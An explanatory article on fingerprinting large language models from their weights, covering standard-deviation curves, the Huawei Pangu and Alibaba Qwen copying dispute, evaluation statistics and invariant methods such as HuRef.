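# Identifying large language models from their weights: weight statistics, attention fingerprints and the need for access

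## What a weight fingerprint is and who can read it

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save the weights at different points in a model's development, in files called checkpoints. Once a company publishes a checkpoint, anyone can download it, train it further and release the result under a new name. A weight fingerprint is a number or pattern, computed from the weights, that tends to survive further training and so links the new model to the original.

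A weight fingerprint is meant to show only whether the makers of one model started from another model's weights. In *SoK*, a survey that also introduced the test collection LeaFBench, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial part of its source's learned parameters, whether through copying, theft or later modification. A shared design is not enough, since models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use much the same building blocks. The networking company Cisco, which released a free fingerprinting tool in 2026, points out that a configuration file can describe a model's architecture but cannot show whether anyone copied the weights.

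### The parts of a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 4,000 numbers per row, the matrix has 400 million weights. The rows for the input text pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

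Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Three matrices, Q, K and V, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it takes in. A fourth matrix, O, converts the combined values back into the form the rest of the model uses. These four are called the attention projection matrices. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Its "up" and "gate" matrices expand the vector, and its "down" matrix shrinks it again. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) treats a model as just these seven matrices in each layer. The normalisation layers, which keep the vectors at a steady scale, have far fewer weights, with one vector of 4,000 numbers each in the example above.

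After the last layer, an output matrix $W$ turns the final vector $h$ into a raw score for every possible next token. These scores are the logits, $z = Wh + b$, where $b$ is a learned offset that many models lack. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the program uses these to pick the next token. Chatbot users normally see only the chosen tokens.

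### How one model comes from another

Developers commonly build on other people's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from the site and found a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage base models.

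Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Many developers train only an adapter, a set of small add-on matrices that they can later merge into the original weights. Continued pretraining uses general text, and far more of it. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, mention runs of trillions of tokens, which can move the weights much further from their original values.

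Some methods change the model's shape as well. Upcycling starts a larger model from a smaller one's weights. The larger model is usually a mixture of experts, whose layers hold several feed-forward blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Pruning deletes neurons, channels or whole layers, so the parent's and child's matrices may no longer have the same dimensions, and comparing them number by number requires first working out which rows survived. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, so the result has more than one parent. Quantisation changes the weights less, rounding each one so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Merging and quantisation are both common. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), quantised copies make up a large proportion of the language models on Hugging Face, and merged models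 there often become more popular than their parents.

Distillation trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs and copies no weights from the teacher, so the student's starting weights may come from a different model. For example, NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a checkpoint that DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek's own model, R1. AceReason's weights therefore derive from Qwen's. R1 shaped the model's reasoning, but comparing weights would not be expected to reveal that influence.

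Definitions differ on whether a model distilled from another counts as its descendant. The *Model Provenance Constitution*, Cisco's definition of when two models are related, counts distillation as descent. It does not count two separate training runs that merely share a random seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Zhang and Goldstein do count a shared seed, and they treat models with different starting weights as unrelated however much training data they have in common. Each definition suits its purpose. Cisco is concerned with inherited vulnerabilities and licence terms, and a shared seed passes on neither. Zhang and Goldstein want to know what can be learned from the weights, and a shared starting point leaves traces in them. They call their relation weight homology, which covers any shared origin of two models' weights, including the random start. A derived model is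 a narrower case, where training began from another model's weights. Any error rate for a fingerprint depends on which of these relations the testers used to label pairs of models as related.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and similar answers

A fingerprint in this sense is a feature an examiner finds in a model as it is, whereas a watermark is something the owner plants beforehand, such as a secret phrase that triggers a fixed reply or a pattern of bits in the weights. Shao and colleagues note that planting a watermark can degrade the model, usually takes extra training, and cannot protect models already released. The terms are not used consistently, however. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "fingerprinting" for both, and call the found kind intrinsic and the planted kind invasive. Watermarks in generated text are a separate technology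 that helps people trace the text rather than the model.

Two models can give similar answers even if neither was copied from the other, so comparing answers is not a reliable substitute for comparing weights. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts and found heavy overlap between different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers.

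Schaeffer and colleagues nonetheless think the original paper overstated its case, and their main complaint matters for fingerprinting too. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are easy to tell apart. When Schaeffer and colleagues took answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. Inferring copying from similar answers therefore requires knowing how similar the answers of unrelated models are.

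A model's answers can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same, for example when an operator gives it a new system prompt (a set of standing instructions).

### Three levels of access

With white-box access, the examiner can read the weights and run the model with all its internal values visible. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* needs this kind of access because it must download the weights. Its documentation defines five signals that the tool computes from them. For one signal, the tool picks a set of anchor tokens, measures the angle between each pair of their embedding rows, and correlates the resulting table with the same table for the other model. Another signal compares the normalisation vectors, which Cisco says stay stable during fine-tuning.

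Grey-box access gives the examiner some internal signals, such as token probabilities or activations (the intermediate values inside a running model), but not the weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a grey-box method from the company VAIL. The method feeds a model fixed tokens, reads the logits, and extracts from them a linear approximation of what the model does. The fingerprint is the list of sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. Chang and colleagues call this a behavioural fingerprint, but a user who sees only text could not compute it.

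With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read the returned text. This was enough to link Llama3-V, which a group of Stanford students released in 2024, to an existing model, MiniCPM. Examiners showed Llama3-V rare oracle-bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and asked for the modern characters. MiniCPM had learned these from unusual training data, and an independently trained model was unlikely to know them. Xu and colleagues report that the students acknowledged the violation and withdrew their model after public scrutiny. Zhang and Goldstein note that this approach depends on having the right prompts, which outsiders may not know.

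Most papers distinguish only two levels of access, and they define them differently. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts output probabilities as black-box information. A "black-box" method may therefore need information that a given service doesn't return.

### Counting a test's mistakes

Most fingerprinting methods end in a similarity score, and someone has to decide how high is high enough. Suppose a method produces these scores for nine invented pairs of models:

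| Pairs | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Four related pairs | 0.97, 0.91, 0.84, 0.58 |
| Five unrelated pairs | 0.66, 0.41, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the test identifies three of the four related pairs (a true-positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flags none of the unrelated ones (a false-positive rate of 0%). With a threshold of 0.50, it identifies all four but also flags one in five unrelated pairs, a false-positive rate of 20%. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Shao and colleagues want few false positives because each one is a wrongful accusation, and Cisco's *Constitution* treats doubtful pairs as unrelated for much the same reason.

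The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such comparisons, and the related pair scores higher in all but one (0.58 against 0.66), so the AUC is 19/20 = 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even with this AUC, any threshold misses at least a quarter of the related pairs or wrongly flags at least a fifth of the unrelated ones.

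A p-value instead measures how often two unrelated models would score at least as high as the observed score by chance. If a new pair scored 0.84, higher than all five unrelated pairs, the p-value would be (0 + 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.17, because the usual convention also counts the new pair. With only five unrelated pairs, even a perfect score of 1 could not give a lower p-value. A convincing p-value requires a great many unrelated pairs or a mathematical model of chance. Zhang and Goldstein's method uses a mathematical model.

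Small test sets can also make false-positive rates look lower than they are. A test that wrongly flags 20% of unrelated pairs in the long run would still classify five out of five unrelated pairs correctly about a third of the time.

Cisco tested its tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs with a threshold of 0.70 and got four wrong. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model down to 4 narrower layers, so they appear to be related pairs the tool missed rather than unrelated pairs it wrongly matched. However, according to the tool's documentation, Cisco weighted the five signals using a 111-pair benchmark. If that is the same set, the result partly measures how well Cisco fitted the tool to its own test.

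### Tracing the models that companies use

Companies now routinely deploy models whose ancestry they have not checked. Cisco cites Composer 2, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor that is partly built on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. A model can inherit a hidden backdoor or a restrictive licence from the one it is built on. When someone finds a flaw in a base model, a security team needs to know which of its other models share those weights, and it cannot work this out from the publisher's name.

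In August 2026, Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL tested whether fingerprints can help trace a model's origins. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents which ones start from Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama and which from its own. For each Nemotron model, they found the nearest neighbours in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They did this with both Cisco's weight signals (a catalogue of 184 models, 15 neighbours) and VAIL's logit method (1,159 models, 100 neighbours).

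| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by logits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods recover the documented order. To test whether chance could explain this, Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. No shuffle matched the real ordering for the weights (p = 0.00001), and one did for the logits (p = 0.00002). These p-values may be somewhat too small, since several of the models are variants from one series and not really independent.

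One likely reason the share is only 20.9%, even though these models contain Qwen's weights, is that their Nemotron siblings, also built on Qwen, take up places in the neighbourhood without counting as Qwen models. The result is evidence about groups of models and can't settle whether any single pair is related. NVIDIA had already disclosed the lineage, so the study exposed no hidden copying. Cisco advises companies to treat a match as grounds for further inquiry and to ask vendors about base checkpoints and distillation teachers.

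The two methods disagree most about the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights. The logits of these models are noticeably closer to Qwen's than the catalogue average, but their weights are no closer. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, so the logits may be similar because the models were trained on Qwen's output, even though their weights are not derived from Qwen's. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot separate its effect from that of differences between the two catalogues.

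## The spread of attention weights from layer to layer

One of the simplest weight fingerprints uses the standard deviation of each attention matrix, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) tracked this number from a model's first layer to its last. They found that the curve differs between model families and hardly changes during fine-tuning. They used it to argue that Huawei had built one of its models on Alibaba's weights, which Huawei denies. Later papers call the method PDF, for parameter distribution fingerprinting.

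### From matrices to a correlation

The calculation starts with the four attention projection matrices, Q, K, V and O, in each layer. For a matrix with $N$ weights $w_i$ and average weight $\bar{w}$, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i - \bar{w})^2}.$$

The standard deviations of the Q matrices, listed in layer order, form the model's standard-deviation curve for Q. The other three types of matrix each have their own curve. This reduces a 48-layer model with billions of weights to 4 × 48 = 192 numbers.

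Some models have larger weights than others throughout, so Yoon and colleagues put every curve on a common scale. They subtract the curve's mean $\mu$ from each value and divide by the standard deviation $s$ of the curve itself:

$$\hat{\sigma}_l = \frac{\sigma_l - \mu}{s},$$

where $l$ is the layer. To compare two models with $L$ layers each, they compute the Pearson correlation, which for normalised curves is the average product of matching values:

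$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat{\sigma}^A_l\,\hat{\sigma}^B_l.$$

A correlation of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Each pair of models has four correlations, one per matrix type.

Here are the Q curves of three invented models with four layers each:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
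| A | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 1 |
| B | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.14 |

Model A's values have a mean of 0.023 and a standard deviation of about 0.0022, so its normalised curve is −1.34, −0.45, 1.34, 0.45. Model B's is −1.18, −0.78, 1.18, 0.78. The four products are 1.58, 0.35, 1.58 and 0.35, which average about 0.96. B's weights are nearly 50% larger than A's, but both curves start low, peak in the third layer and dip slightly in the fourth. C's curve zigzags, so two of its four products with A are negative and nearly cancel the other two.

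If two models have different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter curve by linear interpolation, filling in values along straight lines between the known points. Model A's four-layer curve, stretched to seven layers, would become 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.024, 0.026, 0.025, 0.024. This assumes that the spread changes smoothly with depth and that layers at the same relative depth in the two models correspond.

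Real derived models can violate the second assumption. SOLAR-10.7B's developers built its 48 layers from Mistral-7B's 32 by joining copies of the first 24 and the last 24, so Mistral's layers 9 to 24 appear twice. SOLAR's 25th layer therefore started as a copy of Mistral's 9th, but stretching the layer sequence evenly would compare it with a point near Mistral's 17th.

Yoon and colleagues chose the attention matrices for practical reasons. Someone copying a model can easily alter its small vectors, such as its biases and normalisation weights. Upcycling a model to a mixture of experts directly changes its feed-forward matrices but can leave its attention matrices intact.

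### Why further training barely moves the curve

Training changes a matrix $W$ by adding some matrix of updates $\Delta$. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(W+\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}(W) + \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(W,\Delta).$$

If the updates are independent of the original weights, the last term is close to zero in a matrix with millions of entries. When the updates have $k$ times the standard deviation of the weights, the new standard deviation is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{1+k^2}$. With $k = 0.1$, it increases by only about 0.5%. In model A, the first layer's value would go from 0.0200 to 0.0201, still far below the second layer's 0.0220.

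Larger updates have a much greater effect. The standard deviation rises by 4.4% with $k = 0.3$ and by 41% with $k = 1$. The normalisation removes any factor common to all layers, so the curve changes shape only if the rise differs between layers. For example, if only model A's first layer received updates as large as its weights, that layer's standard deviation would rise to about 0.028, and the correlation between the old and new curves would fall from 1 to about −0.23.

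Actual training updates are not independent noise, partly because many developers use weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero. Shrinking a matrix by a tenth lowers its standard deviation by 10%, twenty times the 0.5% effect of an independent change of the same size. The 0.5% figure is therefore a good explanation of why light fine-tuning preserves the curve, but only tests on models with known histories can show whether the curve survives trillions of tokens of continued pretraining.

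The standard deviation doesn't depend on where each weight sits in the matrix, so shuffling a model's neurons to disguise it leaves the curve unchanged. Rescaling individual layers, however, can alter the curve without changing the model's answers. A matching curve is indirect evidence of copying, because the method doesn't compare individual weights, and two matrices can have the same standard deviation without having any weights in common.

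### Tests on models of known origin

Yoon and colleagues checked the method on four derived models whose makers had disclosed the parent. NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two models' curves are almost identical. OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, two reasoning models that different groups fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, also keep their parent's curves.

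The fourth model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, is a harder case because its architecture differs substantially from that of its parent. Alibaba upcycled it from a dense model (one without separate experts) with 1.8 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues still found strong similarities in the attention curves. They judged all four cases by overlaying the curves, which shows that the patterns persist but not how high a correlation to expect from a derived model.

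In a comparison of twelve models from several families, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Because these ranges overlap heavily, a correlation of 0.6 is almost no help in telling whether two models are related.

The twelve models also have limited variety. Of the fourteen models that Yoon and colleagues name in their experiments, nine come from Alibaba and three belong to the Llama family. The other two are OLMoE, an openly documented mixture-of-experts model, and the Huawei model under investigation. Comparisons between models from separate developers therefore cover very few developers.

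Yoon and colleagues doubt that the method works reliably on models with fewer than a billion parameters. They suggest that smaller matrices give noisier standard deviations and that the weights of small models may fluctuate more during training. But matrix size alone adds very little noise. For $N$ independent, normally distributed weights, the relative error of the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{2N}$. A model with half a billion parameters might have Q matrices of 896 × 896, or about 800,000 weights, which makes the error less than 0.1%. Unstable training is a more plausible problem, as is the smaller number of layers in many small models, which leaves fewer points on each curve.

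### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had upcycled the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model Alibaba published in 2024, despite presenting Pangu as trained from scratch.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. On a graph the curves were often hard to tell apart. Yoon and colleagues also found a close match in the three types of feed-forward matrix. As a control, they showed that Qwen2.5-14B differs substantially from another Alibaba model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, but one control pair cannot show how often unrelated models match.

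HonestAGI later added more evidence to its GitHub page. The page disappeared, but sweetsky123 posted a copy in *LLM-Fingerprint*. HonestAGI reports there that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have similar curves for their normalisation weights and for the biases added to their queries, keys and values. These biases were a distinctive feature of Qwen models up to version 2.5, and most other open models no longer use them. HonestAGI also mentions messages from people claiming to be whistleblowers at Huawei, but acknowledges that it could not confirm who they were.

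Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", which directly contradicts HonestAGI's claim. The lab also said the model was the first large one built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips and had architectural innovations. Neither point rules out upcycling, which changes a model's architecture by design and can be done on any suitable hardware.

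HonestAGI also cited as evidence a notice in Huawei's published files reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked copyright in its code as they require, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The notice shows that Huawei's programmers used some of Alibaba's code, but they could have done so and still trained entirely new weights. Reusing code could also explain why Pangu has the unusual biases at all, though not why their values follow a similar curve.

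The accusers' identity also attracted suspicion. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* describes the analysis as anonymous. The paper lists six names but no institution except the "Honest AGI Community", and zhangxinyue reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. These doubts are a reason to distrust the whistleblower messages, which nobody else can check. They matter much less for the correlations, because both companies had published their weights and anyone could repeat the calculation.

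Some commenters on Chinese developer forums made the more substantial objection that standard deviations are not enough to establish that two models are related.

### How strong the correlation is as evidence

Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values for their correlations, but the usual p-value for a Pearson correlation assumes that the points on a curve are independent, and neighbouring layers are not. If the spread rises or falls gradually with depth, each layer's value is a good predictor of the next. In the extreme case where the values rise in a straight line in both models, the correlation is exactly 1 whatever the weights are, and more layers add no evidence.

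A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If neighbouring values correlate at $a$ in one curve and $b$ in the other, $n$ layers are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent points. Suppose that two models have 48 layers each and that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9. The 48 layers are then worth only about five points. A correlation of 0.927 would have a p-value below $10^{-20}$ with 48 independent points, but only about 0.02 with five. The value of 0.9 is an assumption for illustration, and the true figure would have to come from the curves themselves. Interpolation makes the problem worse, because the points it adds contain no new information.

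The usual test is also unsuitable because it measures how surprising a correlation would be if the true correlation were zero, whereas most pairs in the twelve-model comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. With 48 independent layers, a correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, so many ordinary pairs would count as significantly related. A useful p-value would measure how often unrelated models reach 0.927.

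Twelve models form 66 pairs, which is too few to estimate this well. Even if Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than all 65 other pairs, the counting method described earlier would give a p-value of 1/66, or about 0.015. Even that would overstate the evidence, because the pairs share models and many of them come from a single company.

Unrelated models may have similar curves because their developers made similar choices. The starting scale of the weights, the learning rate, weight decay and the placement of normalisation layers can affect how large the weights become at each depth. Training data may also matter. When Zhang and Goldstein trained small models from different random starts, those trained on the same data showed some similar patterns in their attention matrices, although their weights did not correspond.

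The range within the Qwen family supports the same conclusion. Some Qwen models may share weights, but if the pairs scoring close to 0.9 do not, a shared training recipe is enough to produce such scores, and Pangu's 0.867 for Q would not stand out among them. A good control would be to train several models of the same design from different random starts, some with the same recipe and some with different ones, and see how closely their curves match.

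The result for O is weaker evidence than Yoon and colleagues suggest. They consider the correlation of 0.973 especially significant because, they write, the O matrices usually change more than the others during further training. But if so, a derived model should resemble its parent least in O, and here O is the closest match. HonestAGI also concedes on its GitHub page that some other models overlap in V and O. The Q and K curves may therefore be more informative, even though their correlations are lower.

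Yoon and colleagues cite Huawei's reported training run for Pangu, which they give as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, as proof that the fingerprint survives long training. This argument is circular, because Pangu is evidence of survival only if it started from Qwen's weights, which is what the fingerprint is supposed to show. The three fine-tuned models in their validation do not test training on anything like that scale.

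The match is still worth taking seriously. Pangu resembles Qwen2.5-14B in all four attention matrices and in the feed-forward matrices, biases and normalisation weights. A shared recipe could affect all of these at once, so the similarities are not independent. However, a shared recipe should make Qwen2.5-14B resemble Alibaba's other models most closely. It is hard to see why Huawei, working separately, would have produced a model closer to Qwen2.5-14B than most of Alibaba's own models are. The curves justified suspicion, and the obvious next step was to compare the individual weights.

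### Comparing Pangu's weights with Qwen's directly

*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) made that comparison in August, a month after Huawei's denial. Its method was an early version of the alignment test that Zhang and Goldstein published the following year. The method searches for a way to match the columns of one model's embedding matrix to the columns of the other's, then calculates how likely unrelated models would be to match this closely.

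Pangu and Qwen have different vocabularies, so their embedding matrices can't simply be compared row by row. HonestAGI suspected that Huawei had changed the vocabulary to hide the copying. The two vocabularies share 101,486 tokens, and Zhang compared only the rows for those. The score was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, with a reported p-value of $10^{-3{,}222{,}373}$. The formula used gives an upper limit on the p-value, and the true value should be smaller when the score is above half the maximum, as it is here.

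The matrices linking the two models were also close to permutations, so most columns in one model had a single clear counterpart in the other. Similar training recipes could explain why two models have weights of similar size in each layer, but not why thousands of columns match one to one, because nothing makes models that start from different random weights store the same feature in corresponding columns. Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B.

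This is much stronger evidence than the standard-deviation curves, and it supports HonestAGI's central claim. The 2026 version of the paper is more guarded. In it, Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu among 25 models chosen for further comparisons, list it as a model "of unclear origin", and state that the test is not designed to make direct accusations.

The test gives the same result whichever model comes first, so it cannot distinguish the copier from the source. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B in 2024 and Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE in mid-2025, so copying from Qwen to Pangu is the simplest explanation, although the dates alone do not exclude an earlier, unpublished model from which both descend. Shared ancestry also does not show how much training Huawei did afterwards. An upcycled model can still be trained extensively, so evidence that Pangu began with Qwen's weights would contradict Huawei's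 account of its origin but would not show that the reported training on 13 trillion tokens never took place.

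## Fingerprints that survive a rewriting of the weights

Two sets of weights can differ in almost every number and still give the same answer to every prompt. Someone who wants to disguise a copied model can therefore rewrite its weights without retraining it or making it worse. To survive this, a fingerprint must be an invariant, a quantity that stays the same when the weights change but the model's behaviour does not. The standard-deviation curve is invariant under only some rewritings. Researchers have looked for more robust invariants, mostly in products of attention matrices.

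### How different weights can define the same model

The simplest rewriting reorders the neurons of a feed-forward block. Each neuron has one column in the up matrix, one column in the gate matrix and one row in the down matrix. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so moving a neuron's columns and row together doesn't change the output. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each block, and reordering them in any way leaves both the model's output and its standard-deviation curve unchanged.

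A rewriter can also change the coordinates of the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Reordering them leaves the model's output unchanged if every matrix is changed to match. The same is true of rotating them in most current models, because the normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its length, which rotation preserves. Rotation replaces every weight with a mixture of others, but the sum of the squared weights in each matrix stays the same. Since the average weight is usually close to zero, the standard deviation barely changes.

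Before rotating, however, the rewriter has to deal with the normalisation weights, which multiply each coordinate separately. The rewriter usually multiplies them into the next matrices and sets the originals to 1. The model behaves as before, but the standard deviations of Q, K and V change by amounts that can differ from layer to layer, which alters the shape of the curve.

The easiest way to change the curve is to scale one matrix up and another down to compensate. In a standard attention layer, doubling the queries and halving the keys doesn't change how well they match. In the earlier example, model A's Q curve was 0.020, 0.022, 0.026, 0.024. Doubling the Q weights in its second layer and halving the K weights there changes the curve to 0.020, 0.044, 0.026, 0.024. The correlation between the old and new curves is about −0.02, although the two models produce the same outputs.

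### Rewriting queries and keys

Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two tokens, written as rows. The query of the first is $xW_Q$ and the key of the second is $yW_K$. Apart from a constant, the score for how well they match is

$$(xW_Q)(yW_K)^\top = x\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,y^\top,$$

where $\top$ means that rows and columns change places. The two matrices affect the score only through their product $W_QW_K^\top$. For example,

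$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_QW_K^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now double the first column of $W_Q$ and halve its second column, then do the opposite to $W_K$:

$$W'_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_K=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad W'_QW'^\top_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

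The product is the same, so every score is the same. The standard deviation of the K matrix has risen from 0.43 to 0.89. The Q matrix's standard deviation is still 0.83, but only because the new matrix happens to contain the same four numbers in different places.

The same trick works with any invertible matrix $C$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QC$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(C^{-1})^\top$ gives the product $W_QCC^{-1}W_K^\top$, in which $C$ and its inverse cancel. In the example, $C$ has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal. A rewriter can do the same to V and O, since they affect the model only through the product $W_VW_O$. A real attention layer has several heads, and each compares queries and keys separately, so each head needs its own $C$.

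Many models allow less freedom with queries and keys because they use rotary position encoding. This method, common to the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, groups each head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. The score between two tokens then depends on $W_QRW_K^\top$, where $R$ is the rotation for the distance between them. After a rewriting, this becomes $W_QCRC^{-1}W_K^\top$, which matches the original at every distance only if $CR=RC$ for every such $R$.

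The example fails this test if its two coordinates form a pair. For a token compared with itself there is no rotation, and the old and new products agree. At a distance that produces a quarter turn, the original matrices give

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and the rewritten ones give}\quad\begin{pmatrix}-4&-4\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rewritten model would therefore attend to different words. With rotary encoding, $C$ can only rotate each pair of coordinates and scale both equally. In a head with 128 coordinates, this leaves 128 numbers to choose, two for each of its 64 pairs, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted $C$. Doubling all of Q and halving all of K is still allowed, so the standard-deviation curve can still be changed. Rotary encoding also does not restrict changes to V and O, because it does not rotate the values.

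### HuRef and its dogs

Most later work on invariants builds on *HuRef*, a method that Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They began by treating all of a model's weights as one vector. They found that once pretraining has settled, the vector's direction hardly changes, even through continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they trained a model with an added penalty that pushed the direction away from the original, the model broke.

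The natural score for comparing two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Later papers call this score parameter cosine similarity (PCS). It works only if the weights are in the same places in both models, so reordering the neurons is enough to make it fail.

PCS also depends on details unrelated to lineage. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reprints a PCS of 0.01 for Llama-2-7B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a derived model trained on 13 billion further tokens. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.93 for a pair with the same names. Vocabulary may explain the difference. If a developer adds tokens, the embedding matrix gains rows, and every later number in the flattened list shifts position unless the examiner corrects for it.

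*HuRef* therefore replaces the direction with three invariant terms. Let $E$ be a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of some chosen tokens. The terms for a layer are

$$E\,W_QW_K^\top E^\top,\qquad E\,W_VW_O\,E^\top,\qquad E\,W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}\,E^\top.$$

Each entry of the first term is the score the layer would give a pair of tokens if it received their embeddings directly. The matrix $C$ cancels inside the first two terms. In the third term, multiplying the up matrix by the down matrix sums the contributions of all neurons, so their order doesn't matter. Reordering or rotating the model's coordinates also changes $E$, which exactly undoes the change to the matrices.

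Publishing these terms could reveal information about the weights, so Zeng and colleagues convert them into an image of a dog. A neural network condenses the terms into a short vector, and the image generator StyleGAN2 produces the image from that vector. Models with the same base should produce similar images. The owner can compute the image privately and supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic guarantee that the image came from the real weights.

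The picture is only for display. Most comparisons use the cosine similarity of the invariant terms (ICS). Zhang, Xu and Zheng measured an AUC of 0.987 for ICS on LeaFBench. With false matches limited to 1% of unrelated pairs, ICS identified 88.8% of related pairs.

HuRef has more difficulty identifying models after long continued pretraining. Llama-2-7B has an ICS of 0.995 with Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, but only 0.26 with CodeLlama after 500 billion tokens and 0.23 with the mathematics model Llemma after 700 billion. Scores that low are not conclusive evidence of a relationship. When Chen and colleagues ran HuRef on 27 pairs of independently trained models, 26 scored within 0.1 of zero, but Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.38, higher than CodeLlama or Llemma scored with Llama-2-7B, the model they were trained from.

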